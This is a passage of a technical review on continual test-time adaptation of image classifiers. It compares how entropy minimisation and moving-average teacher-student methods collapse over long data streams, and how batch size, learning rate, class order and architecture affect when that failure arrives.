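| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2 | 25.5 | 99.3 |
| Tissue, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6 | 85.0 | 100.0 |

Before any adaptation, the model labelled a quarter of the foggy pictures "geyser", probably because fog looks like the steam around one. These pictures belonged to many different classes, but entropy minimisation made the model more confident that they were all geysers. It then began to give nearly every other picture the same label.

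At hospital 5, the unadapted model predicted "tumour" for 15.0% of patches when 50.4% contained one, so it missed at least seven tumours in ten. Those patches already lay on the normal side of the fixed boundary, and entropy minimisation moved the remaining tumour patches there too. At hospital 4, where the initial skew was smaller, the same loss almost removed it. Nielen and colleagues' figures therefore show that entropy minimisation can correct a mild bias, although they describe it as amplifying bias.

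Adapting to severe corruption therefore brings the largest potential gains and the greatest risk. On CIFAR-10-C, Guha Majumdar and Saha found that Tent's advantage over the other methods was greatest on the noisiest images, though only in short runs.

Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, study vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with a text description of each class. They prove a result about the last stage of this process, when every picture in a batch has the same top class. If the batch's average entropy is L, the average probability of that class is at least e^(−L). Lowering the entropy towards zero therefore pushes that probability towards 100%. The minimum is 51% at an average entropy of 0.673, 72% at 0.325, and 95% at 0.05.

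This bound holds because a prediction's entropy H is the average of −log p over the classes, weighted by their probabilities, and an average can't be less than its smallest value, which here is −log p for the top class. The top class's probability is therefore at least e^(−H) for each picture, and averaging over the batch gives the bound.

The condition that the model predicts the same class for every picture is demanding. Kang and Guo show that it holds when corruption squeezes the pictures' features close enough to a single direction. They also show that a step on the logits doesn't change which class ranks highest. But Tent updates shared parameters instead of the logits, so in practice the predictions could still stop agreeing.

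An initial skew explains quick failures, such as the fog case, better than slow ones. Nielen and colleagues report shares only before and after adaptation, so their results don't show whether a model that starts out balanced and declines over hundreds of thousands of pictures first develops such a skew.

### Which failure each repair addresses

Several recent methods keep entropy minimisation but try to remove one of its faults. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) targets large, erratic updates. It discards uncertain pictures, whose gradients tend to be large and noisy, and looks for parameter values around which the loss is flat, so that a bad step does less damage. It also regularises the network's internal features. Discarding uncertain pictures isn't enough by itself. In *COME*, Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) tried it with Tent on snowy pictures, and accuracy still rose briefly before falling.

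COME is designed to reduce overconfidence on unreliable pictures. It adds an "I don't know" option to the K classes and minimises the entropy over all K + 1. A model can then lower its loss on an unreadable picture by moving towards "I don't know" instead of picking a class. COME also blocks the part of each update that would lower the loss by making the logits larger overall.

COME raised Tent's average accuracy from 52.8% to 61.2% with a vision transformer on ImageNet-C, when the model was reset for each corruption. Most of the gain came from the limit on logit size, which reached 60.9% alone, while the extra option alone gave 52.7%. But both parts mattered on the hardest corruption, where the limit alone gave 25.5% and the two together gave 51.7%.

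Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the model's confidence that depends on how uncertain the source model was. For K classes, the lowest possible limit is 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−K)). With two classes this is 0.88, low enough to restrict the model's confidence. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes it differs from 1 only after more than 400 decimal places, so the limit has no practical effect.

The long tests confirm this. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim and colleagues added COME to ETA on a ResNet-50. Accuracy fell from 43.24% to 6.34% on CCC-Easy and from 19.03% to 0.56% on CCC-Medium. COME had looked stable in its own test without resets, but that test used a different network and ran through the ImageNet-C corruptions.

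*Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Han, Na and Hwang, 2025) presents a method meant to stop a model from predicting the same class for every image. It assumes that a model should be less sure of a picture when part of the object is hidden. The method masks progressively more of the object in copies of each picture. It trains the model to move its predictions for heavily masked copies towards those for lightly masked ones, and to keep entropy lower on the lightly masked copies. The first rule makes the model use more of the object, and both are meant to prevent a sudden drop in entropy.

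The method makes it harder for a model to end up predicting a single class for every input, but neither rule prevents it. A model that always predicts "geyser" with certainty satisfies the first rule. It breaks the second because all its entropies are zero, but the slope of the loss is also zero at that point, so training doesn't move the model out of this state.

Its results on CCC fit that description. In Lim and colleagues' experiments with a vision transformer, it scored 66.16% on CCC-Easy and 57.99% on CCC-Medium, compared with the source model's 54.92% and 41.74%. On CCC-Hard it averaged 10.97%, below the source model's 14.83%, and its results varied widely between runs.

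Two other repairs target the skew in the predictions. Nielen and colleagues divide each picture's loss by how often the model has recently predicted that picture's class. In the fog example, a picture labelled "geyser" would count about 1/255 as much as one from a class predicted at its even share of 0.1%. This stops a dominant class from causing most of the change to the model.

Kang and Guo instead pull each batch's average prediction towards a reference mix of classes. They estimate this mix in the first few batches from how the unadapted model ranks the classes, because the corruption distorts its rankings less than its probabilities. They prove that when all predictions in a batch are identical, the best solution under their loss still gives every class some probability, whereas plain entropy minimisation gives one class all of it. But the reference then stays fixed. If a camera started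 on a motorway and later reached a town, the method would keep pulling predictions towards the mix of classes seen on the motorway.

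## How errors in self-made labels compound

CoTTA and RoTTA don't minimise entropy, yet both did worse than the source model in the long tests. In each method, the teacher that supplies the pseudo-labels is an average of past versions of the student. A wrong label can therefore change the student and, through it, the teacher, which may then get more labels wrong.

The averaging is meant to weaken this loop. *GMM-COMET* (2026) gives the usual reasoning that an average smooths out the student's noisy updates and so limits the build-up of errors. It usually does so in short tests, but in longer ones much depends on how quickly the source model drops out of the average.

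### How the source model fades from the teacher

The teacher and the student start as identical copies of the source model. Each batch then goes through three steps:

1. The teacher predicts class probabilities for every picture.
2. The student receives a differently altered copy of the same picture, and an optimiser moves its weights one small step towards agreement with the teacher.
3. Every weight in the teacher moves slightly towards the matching weight in the student:

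new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student.

CoTTA and AdaContrast both set β to 0.999, so each update replaces a thousandth of the teacher. Sójka, Masana and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, substitute this formula into itself to find what the teacher consists of after n updates:

teacher = βⁿ × source + (1 − β) × (studentₙ + β × studentₙ₋₁ + … + βⁿ⁻¹ × student₁).

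After n updates, the source model's share is βⁿ. With β = 0.999, it is 37% after 1,000 updates and 0.7% after 5,000. With β = 0.9999, the same decay takes ten times as many updates.

One pass through CIFAR-10-C takes about 2,300 updates in batches of 64. After that pass, the source model still makes up a tenth of the average in a teacher with β = 0.999. In a 20-pass test, its share is below 0.1% by the end of the third pass.

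A small share doesn't by itself make the teacher bad. If the student never changed, every term in the sum would equal the source model, and so would the teacher. The share measures only how strongly averaging keeps the teacher close to the source model. Averaging cancels errors that push the student in different directions on different batches, but it can't cancel a steady push in one direction. If the student drifts by the same amount in the same direction at every update, the teacher eventually drifts just as fast, 999 updates behind.

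### Twenty repetitions and a hundred

Sójka and colleagues varied β while repeating the usual sequence of corruptions 20 times. The table gives mean accuracy over the whole run, in percent. When β is 1, the teacher is frozen and keeps the source model's weights throughout.

| Method and data | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 | β = 0.9999 | β = 1 | Source model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTA, CIFAR-10-C | 14.9 | 55.9 | 78.3 | 68.4 | 56.5 |
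| AdaContrast, CIFAR-10-C | 79.3 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 85.4 | 56.5 |
| CoTTA, ImageNet-C | 23.6 | 52.8 | 50.9 | 35.4 | 18.0 |
| AdaContrast, ImageNet-C | 5.4 | 18.8 | 38.6 | 40.4 | 18.0 |

CoTTA scores 82.2% on a single pass through CIFAR-10-C at its default β of 0.999, but over 20 passes it averages slightly less than the source model. Raising β to 0.9999 brings the 20-pass average to 78.3%, ten points better than a frozen teacher. An owner who tuned β on the 20-pass test would therefore choose 0.9999.

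When Sójka and colleagues extended the test to 100 passes, CoTTA with β = 0.9999 fell well below the frozen version. (They report this run as CIFAR-10-C in the appendix but as ImageNet-C in the main text.) The decay of βⁿ fits both results. On CIFAR-10-C, the source model's share is still about 10% halfway through the 20-pass run and reaches 0.9% only at the end, so the 20-pass average includes a long period when the source model still limited the teacher's drift. Over 100 passes, the share is under 1% for four-fifths of the run.

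The calculation can't predict on which pass accuracy will fall, because that also depends on how fast the student goes wrong. It gives only the share of the source weights that survives the averaging, and leaves out the weights that CoTTA's random resets restore. CoTTA's accuracy fell despite these resets.

*Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues against fixing β. A high β helps when corruption is severe, because pseudo-labels are less reliable, but under mild corruption the teacher can safely update faster. The paper uses the entropy of the teacher's predictions to estimate reliability. This could fail late in a long run, because a teacher that has become confidently wrong also has low entropy.

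### When copied errors grow

Learning from wrong labels doesn't have to make a model worse. *Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity* (2026) describes the exchange of errors with two equations, for a system that also has some labelled data:

student error = (1 − γ) × e₀ + γ × teacher error

new teacher error = β × old teacher error + (1 − β) × student error

Here e₀ is the error from learning with true labels, and γ is the weight on pseudo-labels. When γ is below 1, the teacher's error moves steadily towards e₀. When there is no labelled data, γ = 1. In these equations the student then copies its teacher, so their errors are equal and neither changes.

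The teacher's error grows only if the student makes more mistakes than the teacher. Suppose the student always makes 10% more. With β = 0.999, the teacher's error then rises by a factor of 1.0001 per update and doubles in about 6,900 updates. With β = 0.9999, it doubles in about 69,000. If the student makes fewer mistakes than the teacher, which can happen early in a run, the same feedback lowers the teacher's error.

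Changing conditions can turn students into the worse of the two. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied a classifier that labels a slightly shifted batch of data, trains a replacement on those labels, and repeats. They assume two classes in fixed proportions, a linear classifier that separates most of the data with some margin at every stage, and shifts smaller than that margin. They measure a loss between 0 and 1 that counts mistakes in full and near misses in part. Under these assumptions, one round multiplies the loss by at most

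2/(1 − ρR),

plus terms for the best achievable loss and the limited sample. The largest distance that any point moves is ρ, and the margin is 1/R. If points move by half the margin, the factor is 4. Even when they barely move it is 2, so the guarantee grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

An upper bound can overstate the loss, but Kumar and colleagues also constructed a case in which the loss does grow exponentially. Their lower bound for this case starts at half the initial loss and doubles every two shifts, up to 0.5. A loss of 0.01 can therefore reach 0.5 within 14 shifts, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

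Yet self-training can be the better choice, because the source model may decline faster. In another of their examples, the source model goes from a loss of 0 to a loss of 1 in two shifts. They also tested self-training on classifying American high-school portraits by gender. A model trained on pictures from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on those years but only 75% on pictures from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later pictures raised this to 77%, and self-training through the intervening decades raised it to 84%. In a favourable case, where each class forms a round Gaussian cloud and the first classifier is nearly optimal, self-training on unlimited data ends with the optimal classifier for the final conditions.

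Hairstyles and photography changed permanently between 1935 and 1969, so the source model's disadvantage kept growing. By contrast, a roadside camera records the same change in light every evening. The source model does no worse at dusk on the thousandth day than on the first, but a self-training model has had a thousand days to accumulate errors.

He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound that grows only linearly with the number of shifts. After T shifts of average size Δ, with n unlabelled inputs at each, the error is at most the original error plus terms of order TΔ, T/√n and, ignoring logarithms, 1/√(nT). This is a large improvement for a short sequence, but little reassurance to a camera's owner, because TΔ adds up every change in conditions, including each cycle from day to night and back. If each batch of 64 images counts as a shift, T/√n reaches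 12,500 after 100,000 updates, even though the error can't exceed 1.

The bound also doesn't show that self-training beats leaving the model alone. The first lemma in He and colleagues' paper limits the difference in any classifier's error between two sets of conditions to a multiple of the distance between them. Applied to the source model, the lemma gives a bound without the T/√n term, and the only distance in it is between the training data and today's conditions, however many nights have passed. Both theories also assume that the model is completely retrained after every shift instead of updated by one small step, and neither includes a moving-average teacher.

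### A classifier with two bell curves

Hoang and colleagues do include the moving average, in a classifier simple enough to analyse by hand. Each input is a single number drawn from a bell curve centred at μ₀ for class 0 or μ₁ for class 1. The classifier stores an estimated mean and width for each curve and picks the class whose curve makes the input more likely.

The classifier starts with correct estimates of the class means. It labels each batch of inputs, then moves its estimated mean for each class a fraction α of the way towards the average of the inputs it assigned to that class. Here α corresponds to 1 − β.

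The analysis assumes that the true proportions of the classes, p₀ and p₁, never change. It also assumes that some class 1 inputs are labelled 0 but no class 0 inputs are labelled 1, and that the mislabelled inputs are typical of class 1, with an average of μ₁. Hoang and colleagues write ε for the share of inputs labelled 0 that belong to class 1. They call this the false negative rate, although that term usually means the share of class 1 inputs that a classifier labels 0.

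Let d be the distance between the estimated mean of class 0 and the true mean of class 1. Their Theorem 1 is

new d − old d ≤ α × p₀ × (|μ₀ − μ₁| − old d/(1 − ε)).

When the right-hand side is negative, d must shrink, so the classifier's estimate of class 0 moves towards class 1. This happens whenever ε exceeds 1 − d/|μ₀ − μ₁|. By Corollary 1, the classifier stops predicting class 1 if this condition holds for long enough while ε rises to p₁.

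If the means are 0 and 2, the classes are equally common, α = 0.05 and ε = 10%, then d starts at 2. The right-hand side of the bound is 0.05 × 0.5 × (2 − 2/0.9), or about −0.0056, so the estimated mean of class 0 must move. Once d has fallen to 1.8, the bracket is 2 − 1.8/0.9 = 0, and the bound no longer implies any movement.

The reason is simple. Of the inputs labelled 0, nine-tenths average 0 and one-tenth average 2, so together they average 0.2. The estimate settles there, 1.8 away from class 1. (Flipping 10% of the class 1 labels makes ε slightly smaller than 10%. Of 1,000 inputs, 500 from class 0 and 50 from class 1 would receive the label 0, so ε would be 50/550, or 9.1%, and the movement would stop at 1.82.)

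A constant error rate therefore leaves this classifier biased but working. Only a rising one can take it all the way:

| ε | Estimated mean of class 0 settles at | Distance d | Inputs labelled 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 56% |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 40% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 83% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |

In the last row, the curve for class 0 has spread to cover all the data. The update rate α affects only how fast the estimate approaches these resting points, so slower averaging delays the failure in this model too.

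Hoang and colleagues also simulated the classifier on 6,000 inputs in batches of 10. Both curves had a width of 1, and the other settings were as above. At every step, they randomly flipped 10% of the correct class 1 labels. The flipping rate stayed the same, but ε rose and the two curves merged. Without the flips, the classifier stayed accurate.

The rise probably happens because the boundary between the classes moves. If the widths stay equal, the boundary moves from 1 to 1.1 as the estimated mean of class 0 moves from 0 to 0.2. The share of class 1 inputs on the wrong side then grows from 15.9% to 18.4%, which pulls the estimate further. The theorem describes what happens to the estimate for a given sequence of error rates, so it doesn't derive this feedback.

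The same percentages show that the simulation doesn't match the theorem. Because the two curves overlap, about 16% of each class starts on the wrong side of the boundary, so errors occur in both directions from the beginning. The class 1 inputs on the wrong side also lie close to the boundary, averaging about 0.5 instead of 2, so they pull the estimate much less than the theorem assumes.

The model makes several other simplifications. Conditions stay constant, and the experimenters introduce the first errors, rather than fog or uneven batches causing them. Each class has its own parameters, whereas in a neural network an update prompted by pictures of deer also changes the features the network uses for horses.

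On real images, the classes that merged tended to be those with similar features in the source model. Hoang and colleagues list the distance between classes among the causes of collapse, but in the theorem, doubling the distance between the means doubles d and leaves the condition on ε unchanged. Similar classes must therefore be at greater risk because the model confuses them more often.

### Measuring the labels as they narrow

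In the two-curve model, one label gradually takes over. Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, looked for the same narrowing in a vision transformer that adapted to ImageNet-C. They averaged the teacher's recent predictions and took the exponential of that average's entropy to get an effective number of classes. This number is 1,000 if the labels cover all of ImageNet's classes equally and 50 if they cover 50 equally.

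Error tended to rise as the model's labels covered fewer classes. The number of classes fell gradually even when the classes in the stream were balanced. It fell further when a few classes dominated the stream, and abruptly when the degree of dominance also varied and the model updated quickly. A low number isn't always a fault, since a stream may contain only a few classes.

Amar and Lindenbaum then tested a method called SCALAR, which rescales the latest 1,024 predictions so that every class receives roughly the same total probability, and trains the student partly on the rescaled labels. They used a stream in which 50 classes supplied about 84% of the pictures. By their criterion, the unmodified system collapsed in two of three fast-updating runs, and its error averaged 86.8%. With rescaling, no run collapsed and the error was 48.1%. The true classes were far from balanced, so most of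 the benefit can't have come from more accurate class proportions. When the model updated slowly and was already stable, rescaling raised the error from 47.5% to 49.1%.

Errors can compound even without a separate teacher. Amar and Lindenbaum switched off the anchor in EATA, which learns from its own predictions, and ran it for five passes through a stream with the same 50 dominant classes. Its error rose from 58.1% on the first pass to 78.6% on the fifth, partly because one of the three runs collapsed. With rescaling, the error went from 49.3% to 48.7%.

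### Freezing the teacher

If the loop from student to teacher causes the decline, cutting the loop should stop it. Sójka and colleagues cut it by setting β to 1, which produces what they call an intransigent teacher. The student still learns and makes the final predictions, but it no longer affects the labels it learns from.

In the cleanest comparison, two methods keep only their loss and teacher, with every other safeguard removed. The consistency loss comes from CoTTA and rewards agreement with the teacher, and the contrastive loss comes from AdaContrast. The table shows the percent accuracy of the student, a ResNet-50, with the CCC run at medium difficulty.

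| Loss | Teacher | ImageNet-C, one pass | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | None | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Consistency | Moving average | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency | Frozen | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive | Moving average | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive | Frozen | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

The choice of teacher hardly matters on one pass. Over 20 passes, the moving-average teacher lowers performance by 23 points with the consistency loss and 15 points with the contrastive loss, and the decline begins after the second or third pass. Since β is the only difference within each pair, these results are strong evidence that the moving teacher causes the decline.

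These results are weaker evidence that a student learns much from a frozen teacher. In the same paper, remeasuring the normalisation statistics in batches of 64, with no learning, gives 31.4% on the 20-pass test and 27.3% on CCC. The consistency loss with a frozen teacher gives almost exactly the same scores, so freezing the teacher prevented the damage but produced no measurable gain. The contrastive loss added about five points on each test.

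Freezing the teacher also helped the complete methods. Sójka and colleagues tested AdaContrast, CoTTA, RoTTA and PETAL (a relative of CoTTA that penalizes moving away from the source weights) on CCC and on 20 repetitions of four other datasets. With batches of 64, the original methods ended below the source model in 10 of the 20 combinations of method and dataset. With frozen teachers, this happened once, when PETAL scored 16.3% on CCC and the source model scored 16.8%.

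### What changes inside the student

Overall accuracy can hide damage, because new correct answers may make up for lost ones. Sójka and colleagues therefore measured the negative flip rate, the number of pictures that the source model classifies correctly but the adapted model gets wrong, as a share of all pictures. Suppose the source model gets 565 of 1,000 pictures right. An adapted model that gets 40 of these wrong but 275 others right scores 80%, with a negative flip rate of 4%. One that gets 100 of them wrong but 335 others right also scores 80%, but its negative flip rate is 10%.

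The rate of negative flips rose over time in most of the experiments with moving-average teachers, but stayed level on every dataset with frozen teachers. CoTTA's negative flips kept increasing even where its accuracy was still high. Sójka and colleagues suggest that it might collapse there too in a long enough run, though they haven't shown this.

To track the variety of the student's internal features, they also passed the same 150 pictures through the student every 50 batches and calculated the effective rank of the resulting features. This measure applies the formula for Amar and Lindenbaum's effective number of classes to the strengths of the separate directions in which the features vary. If ten directions were equally strong and the rest were absent, the effective rank would be 10.

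Excluding CCC, six of the original methods' results at this batch size were below the source model's. The effective rank dropped sharply in four of those six, for example by half, and only slightly in the other two. It stayed high with frozen teachers. A student that loses directions has fewer ways to tell classes apart, but a falling rank could just as easily be a result of the bad labels as a cause of more of them.

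### The price of a fixed teacher

A frozen teacher can't pass on what the student learns, and its own mistakes are never corrected. On 20 passes of ImageNet-C in batches of 64, freezing the teacher lowers CoTTA's accuracy by 17.4 points, from 52.8% to 35.4%. The original CoTTA was the best method tested on that stream. On 20 passes of ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects, freezing the teacher lowers accuracy by 11 points.

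On CIFAR-10-C, freezing the teacher keeps CoTTA from collapsing, but its accuracy is only 68.3%, compared with 79.1% from recomputing normalization statistics without any learning. Even if the teacher's labels don't get worse over time, they can still be inaccurate enough to limit the student.

Sójka and colleagues also tried updating the teacher during the first of the 20 passes and then freezing it. On ImageNet-C this brought CoTTA to 45.0%, nearly ten points better than freezing from the start. The result helps to separate two explanations for why freezing works. Freezing the teacher at the source weights both breaks the feedback loop between teacher and student and ties the student to the source model. In this experiment, the loop was broken with a teacher that had already moved away from the source weights.

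On DomainNet, CoTTA scored 49.1% with the same schedule, compared with 56.0% when the teacher was never updated and 54.7% for the source model. The teacher had probably deteriorated during that first pass, and freezing it made the damage permanent. The best time to freeze the teacher therefore depends on how accurate its labels still are, which the owner can't check without correct answers.

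## What decides when failure arrives

How long an adapting model takes to fail depends on the conditions it runs under as well as its method. CoTTA, for example, can gain or lose accuracy as a test gets longer, depending on how many images arrive in each batch. In experiments by Sójka and colleagues, CoTTA with batches of 64 scored 36.8% on one pass through the ImageNet-C corruptions and averaged 52.8% over 20 passes. With batches of 10, it scored 26.4% on one pass and averaged 3.8% over 20. The source model, which doesn't adapt, scores 18.0%. Both versions beat that on one pass, but only the version with batches of 64 beats it over 20.

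### Batch size

Smaller batches give noisier normalisation statistics. On the same 20 passes, remeasuring the statistics without any learning scored 31.4% with batches of 64 and 26.9% with batches of 10, a loss of 4.5 points. CoTTA lost 49 points, so most of its loss must come from what it learned.

Batches of 10 also produce 6.4 times as many updates as batches of 64 from the same images. Sójka and colleagues reduced the learning rate in proportion, so the student should move about as far per image. They don't mention changing β, the weight on the old teacher at each update. If β stayed at 0.999, the teacher moved toward the student 6.4 times as fast per image, as if β were 0.9936 with batches of 64. CoTTA averaged 52.8% with β = 0.999 and 23.6% with β = 0.99 at that batch size. A faster teacher could therefore explain much of the fall, though probably not all.

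Smaller batches don't always do more harm. On the same stream, RoTTA averaged 24.4% with batches of 10 and 13.2% with batches of 64. RoTTA trains on its stored images at fixed intervals, so the smaller batches may have lowered its learning rate without adding updates. Across four teacher-student methods and five long streams, 13 of the 20 combinations ended below the source model with batches of 10, compared with 10 of 20 with batches of 64.

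Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, calculate the cost of a small batch in a model with two equally common classes. Each input is a number from a bell curve centred at −μ or μ with standard deviation σ, and the trained classifier puts its threshold at 0. New conditions then move every input by δ. A fixed classifier keeps its threshold, while an adapting one moves its threshold to the average of the latest n inputs. This cancels the shift but adds the sampling error of the average, so adapting helps only when the shift is larger than about

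√(μ² + σ²)/√n.

With μ = 2 and σ = 1, adaptation helps only if the shift exceeds about 0.7 for batches of 10, or 0.28 for batches of 64. At a shift of 0.5, adaptation would help with batches of 64 but do harm with batches of 10. Nothing accumulates in this model, so it explains why some adaptation is harmful from the start, but not why a method fails late.

Very large batches have a drawback too, because they leave fewer updates for the same number of images. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran Tent on six corruptions, with 10,000 images of each at two severities. Its average accuracy was 83.8% with batches of 32, 85.1% with 128 and 84.8% with 512.

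### Learning rate

Sójka and colleagues also multiplied each method's usual learning rate by 10 and by 50. The table shows mean accuracy (%) over 20 passes with batches of 64.

| Method and data | Usual rate | 10 times | 50 times | Source model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTA, CIFAR-10-C | 56.0 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 56.5 |
| RoTTA, CIFAR-10-C | 82.3 | 80.6 | 28.9 | 56.5 |
| AdaContrast, CIFAR-10-C | 81.8 | 83.6 | 80.4 | 56.5 |
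| CoTTA, ImageNet-C | 52.8 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 18.0 |
| RoTTA, ImageNet-C | 13.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.0 |
| AdaContrast, ImageNet-C | 18.8 | 19.6 | 12.4 | 18.0 |

AdaContrast starts from a much lower learning rate than CoTTA, which makes it look far more tolerant of increases. On ImageNet-C, AdaContrast's usual rate is 0.0002 and CoTTA's is 0.01, fifty times higher, with the same type of optimiser. At 0.01, AdaContrast scores 12.4% and CoTTA 52.8%. An owner therefore can't carry a safe learning rate from one method to another. Freezing the teacher reduced the damage from high rates but didn't always prevent collapse.

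Lowering the rate can keep a method from failing. In another experiment, CoTTA labelled every pixel of simulated driving scenes in which day turned to night 20 times. The score was mean intersection-over-union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class by the total area they cover, then averages over classes. The source model scored 58.4%. CoTTA scored 50.9% at its usual rate, 58.0% at a tenth of it and 61.5% at a hundredth. Its performance declined over the run at the two higher rates, but not at the lowest.

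That result may mean that the lower rate only delayed failure. When steps are small, ten updates at a tenth of the rate move a model about as far as one update at the full rate. If the model drifts steadily in a harmful direction, dividing the rate by ten would make the model last about ten times as long. Twenty passes are too few to distinguish a model that will never fail from one that would fail on the two-hundredth.

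### Class order

Most benchmarks mix the classes evenly, but a camera may see one class for minutes at a time. Researchers imitate this by dividing a stream into time slots and drawing, for each class, the share of its images that goes into each slot. The shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random proportions that add up to one. When its parameter δ is small, most of a class's images land in one slot, so the model receives long runs of images with similar labels. Larger values give every slot a more similar mix of classes.

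A batch with few classes distorts normalisation, because subtracting the batch average removes whatever the images have in common. Suppose a channel averages 4 on vehicles and 0 on everything else. In a batch that is half vehicles, the batch average is 2, so the vehicles average 2 after subtraction. In a batch of only vehicles, the batch average is 4, so the vehicles average 0 after subtraction and the channel no longer indicates that they are vehicles.

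Jhawar and Wang prove that this kind of correction moves the threshold in the wrong direction in their two-class model. Suppose conditions haven't changed, but 90% of inputs now come from the class centred at 2. The average input is 1.6, so the adapting classifier moves its threshold from 0 to 1.6. It then misclassifies about a third of the common class, and its total error rises from 2.3% to 31%. The best threshold is about −0.55, in the opposite direction, because an ambiguous input is now more likely to belong to the common class.

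Remeasured statistics recover when the classes are mixed again, but learned changes persist. During a run of one class, the loss pushes the shared γ and β in similar directions batch after batch, with no images of other classes to offset these updates.

Sójka and colleagues found that stronger grouping of classes lowered accuracy on the 20-pass CIFAR-10-C test, even with frozen teachers. They also found that RoTTA did better with its usual moving teacher when classes were evenly mixed, but with a frozen teacher when they were strongly grouped. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that uneven batches and successive inputs that are related also harm adaptation in models that match pictures to text.

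Jhawar and Wang isolated the effect of order by presenting the same CIFAR-100-C images in a mixed order and a correlated order. They compared Tent, ROID, remeasured statistics, a method called DeYO, and leaving the source model unchanged. Reordering the images could by itself change which option had the lowest error.

### Severity, number of classes and architecture

More severe corruption gives the model more wrong predictions to learn from. In the 2023 experiments on CCC, ETA beat the source model at the easy level but fell far below it at the medium level.

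The number of classes seems to matter less by itself. In the recurring test, RoTTA lasted about as long on the ten classes of CIFAR-10-C as on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100-C. But a setting chosen for one number of classes can fail badly with another. For example, EATA skips images whose predictions have a cosine similarity to the recent average above a set threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 when two predictions have the same proportions. If the average is spread evenly over C classes, the similarity can't fall below 1/√C, which is 0.03 for 1,000 classes and 0.32 for ten.

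Press and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.05 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which lets confident predictions through. Guha Majumdar and Saha used the same cut-off with ten classes, where it would reject almost every image once the average had evened out. Their version of EATA would then have learned too little to drift far, which probably explains why it differed by only 0.09 points, on average, from remeasuring the statistics without learning.

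Architecture can reverse a result, as when EATA failed with a vision transformer. Sójka and colleagues used labels to choose CoTTA's learning rate for each network on the short ImageNet-C test, then ran 20 passes. With ResNeXt-50, a convolutional network, CoTTA scored 57.1% against the source model's 21.1%. With three other networks, it scored below the source model. For example, it scored 35.3% against 39.8% with ViT-B/16. When they chose the rate on the long test, none of those three fell below its source model, but the largest gain among them was only 1.9 points.

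### Three results for Tent on CIFAR-10-C

Three groups ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C without resets and got results that seem to conflict. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse over 256 batches, and Press and colleagues saw none after 100 million images. Sójka and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 20.1% over 20 passes, compared with 56.5% for the source model.

| | 256-batch run | 20-pass run | 100-million-image run |
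|---|---|---|---|
| Images | About 16,000 | 3 million | 100 million |
| Updates | 256 | About 47,000 | About 1.6 million |
| Batch size | Probably 64 | 64 | Probably 64 |
| Optimiser and rate | Adam, 0.001 | Adam, 0.001 | Perhaps SGD, 0.00025 |
| Corruptions | Six, highest severity | All 15, highest severity | Highest severity |
| Outcome | No collapse | 20.1% on average | No collapse |

Some of these entries are inferences. Guha Majumdar and Saha don't give their stream's batch size, but their accuracies correspond to whole numbers of correct images if each batch had 64 images. Press and colleagues give a batch size of 64 and SGD with a learning rate of 0.00025 as their general settings for Tent, but they don't give separate settings for CIFAR-10-C.

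The difference in length is enough to explain why the shortest run and the 20-pass run gave different results. A single pass takes about 2,300 updates, so the 256-batch run was only about a ninth as long as one pass. After a full pass, Sójka and colleagues found that Tent's accuracy was 77.8%, still 21 points above the source model but already slightly below the 79.2% reached by remeasuring statistics without learning. If the long run began the same way, Tent averaged only about 17% over the other 19 passes.

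Tent survived a run of 100 million images, more than 30 times as long as the run in which it failed, so length can't explain the difference. Batch size is also an unlikely explanation if both runs used 64. Tent still collapsed in Sójka and colleagues' test with batches of 10 and a proportionally lower learning rate, averaging 39.0%. Both streams used the highest corruption severity, although the order of corruptions and the network may have differed.

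The optimiser is a stronger candidate. SGD moves each parameter by the learning rate times the slope of the loss. Adam divides the slope by its recent typical size, so a parameter moves by roughly the learning rate itself when successive slopes agree. In the earlier two-channel example, SGD at 0.00025 raised one γ by about 0.00002 per update. Adam at 0.001 would raise it by about 0.001, 50 times as much. At that ratio, 47,000 Adam updates would move the model further than 1.6 million SGD updates. The ratio in a real network will differ, but counting updates isn't enough to compare runs with different optimisers.

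Tent's settings can decide whether it fails. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) ran Tent ten times through CIFAR-100-C in batches of 10, varying only the learning rate and the momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. The best combination scored 60.4% and another scored 28.7%, compared with 53.6% for the source model.

This doesn't settle the conflict on CIFAR-10-C. If Press and colleagues used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 there, as the other two groups did, the optimiser can't explain the conflict. They also ran a version in which the corruptions changed gradually, but report only that Tent didn't fall to chance level. Chance is 10% on this dataset, so an accuracy of 20.1% would also be consistent with that report. Rerunning the 100-million-image stream with both optimisers, and comparing accuracy with the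 source model's throughout, would resolve the question.

### Choosing settings without labels

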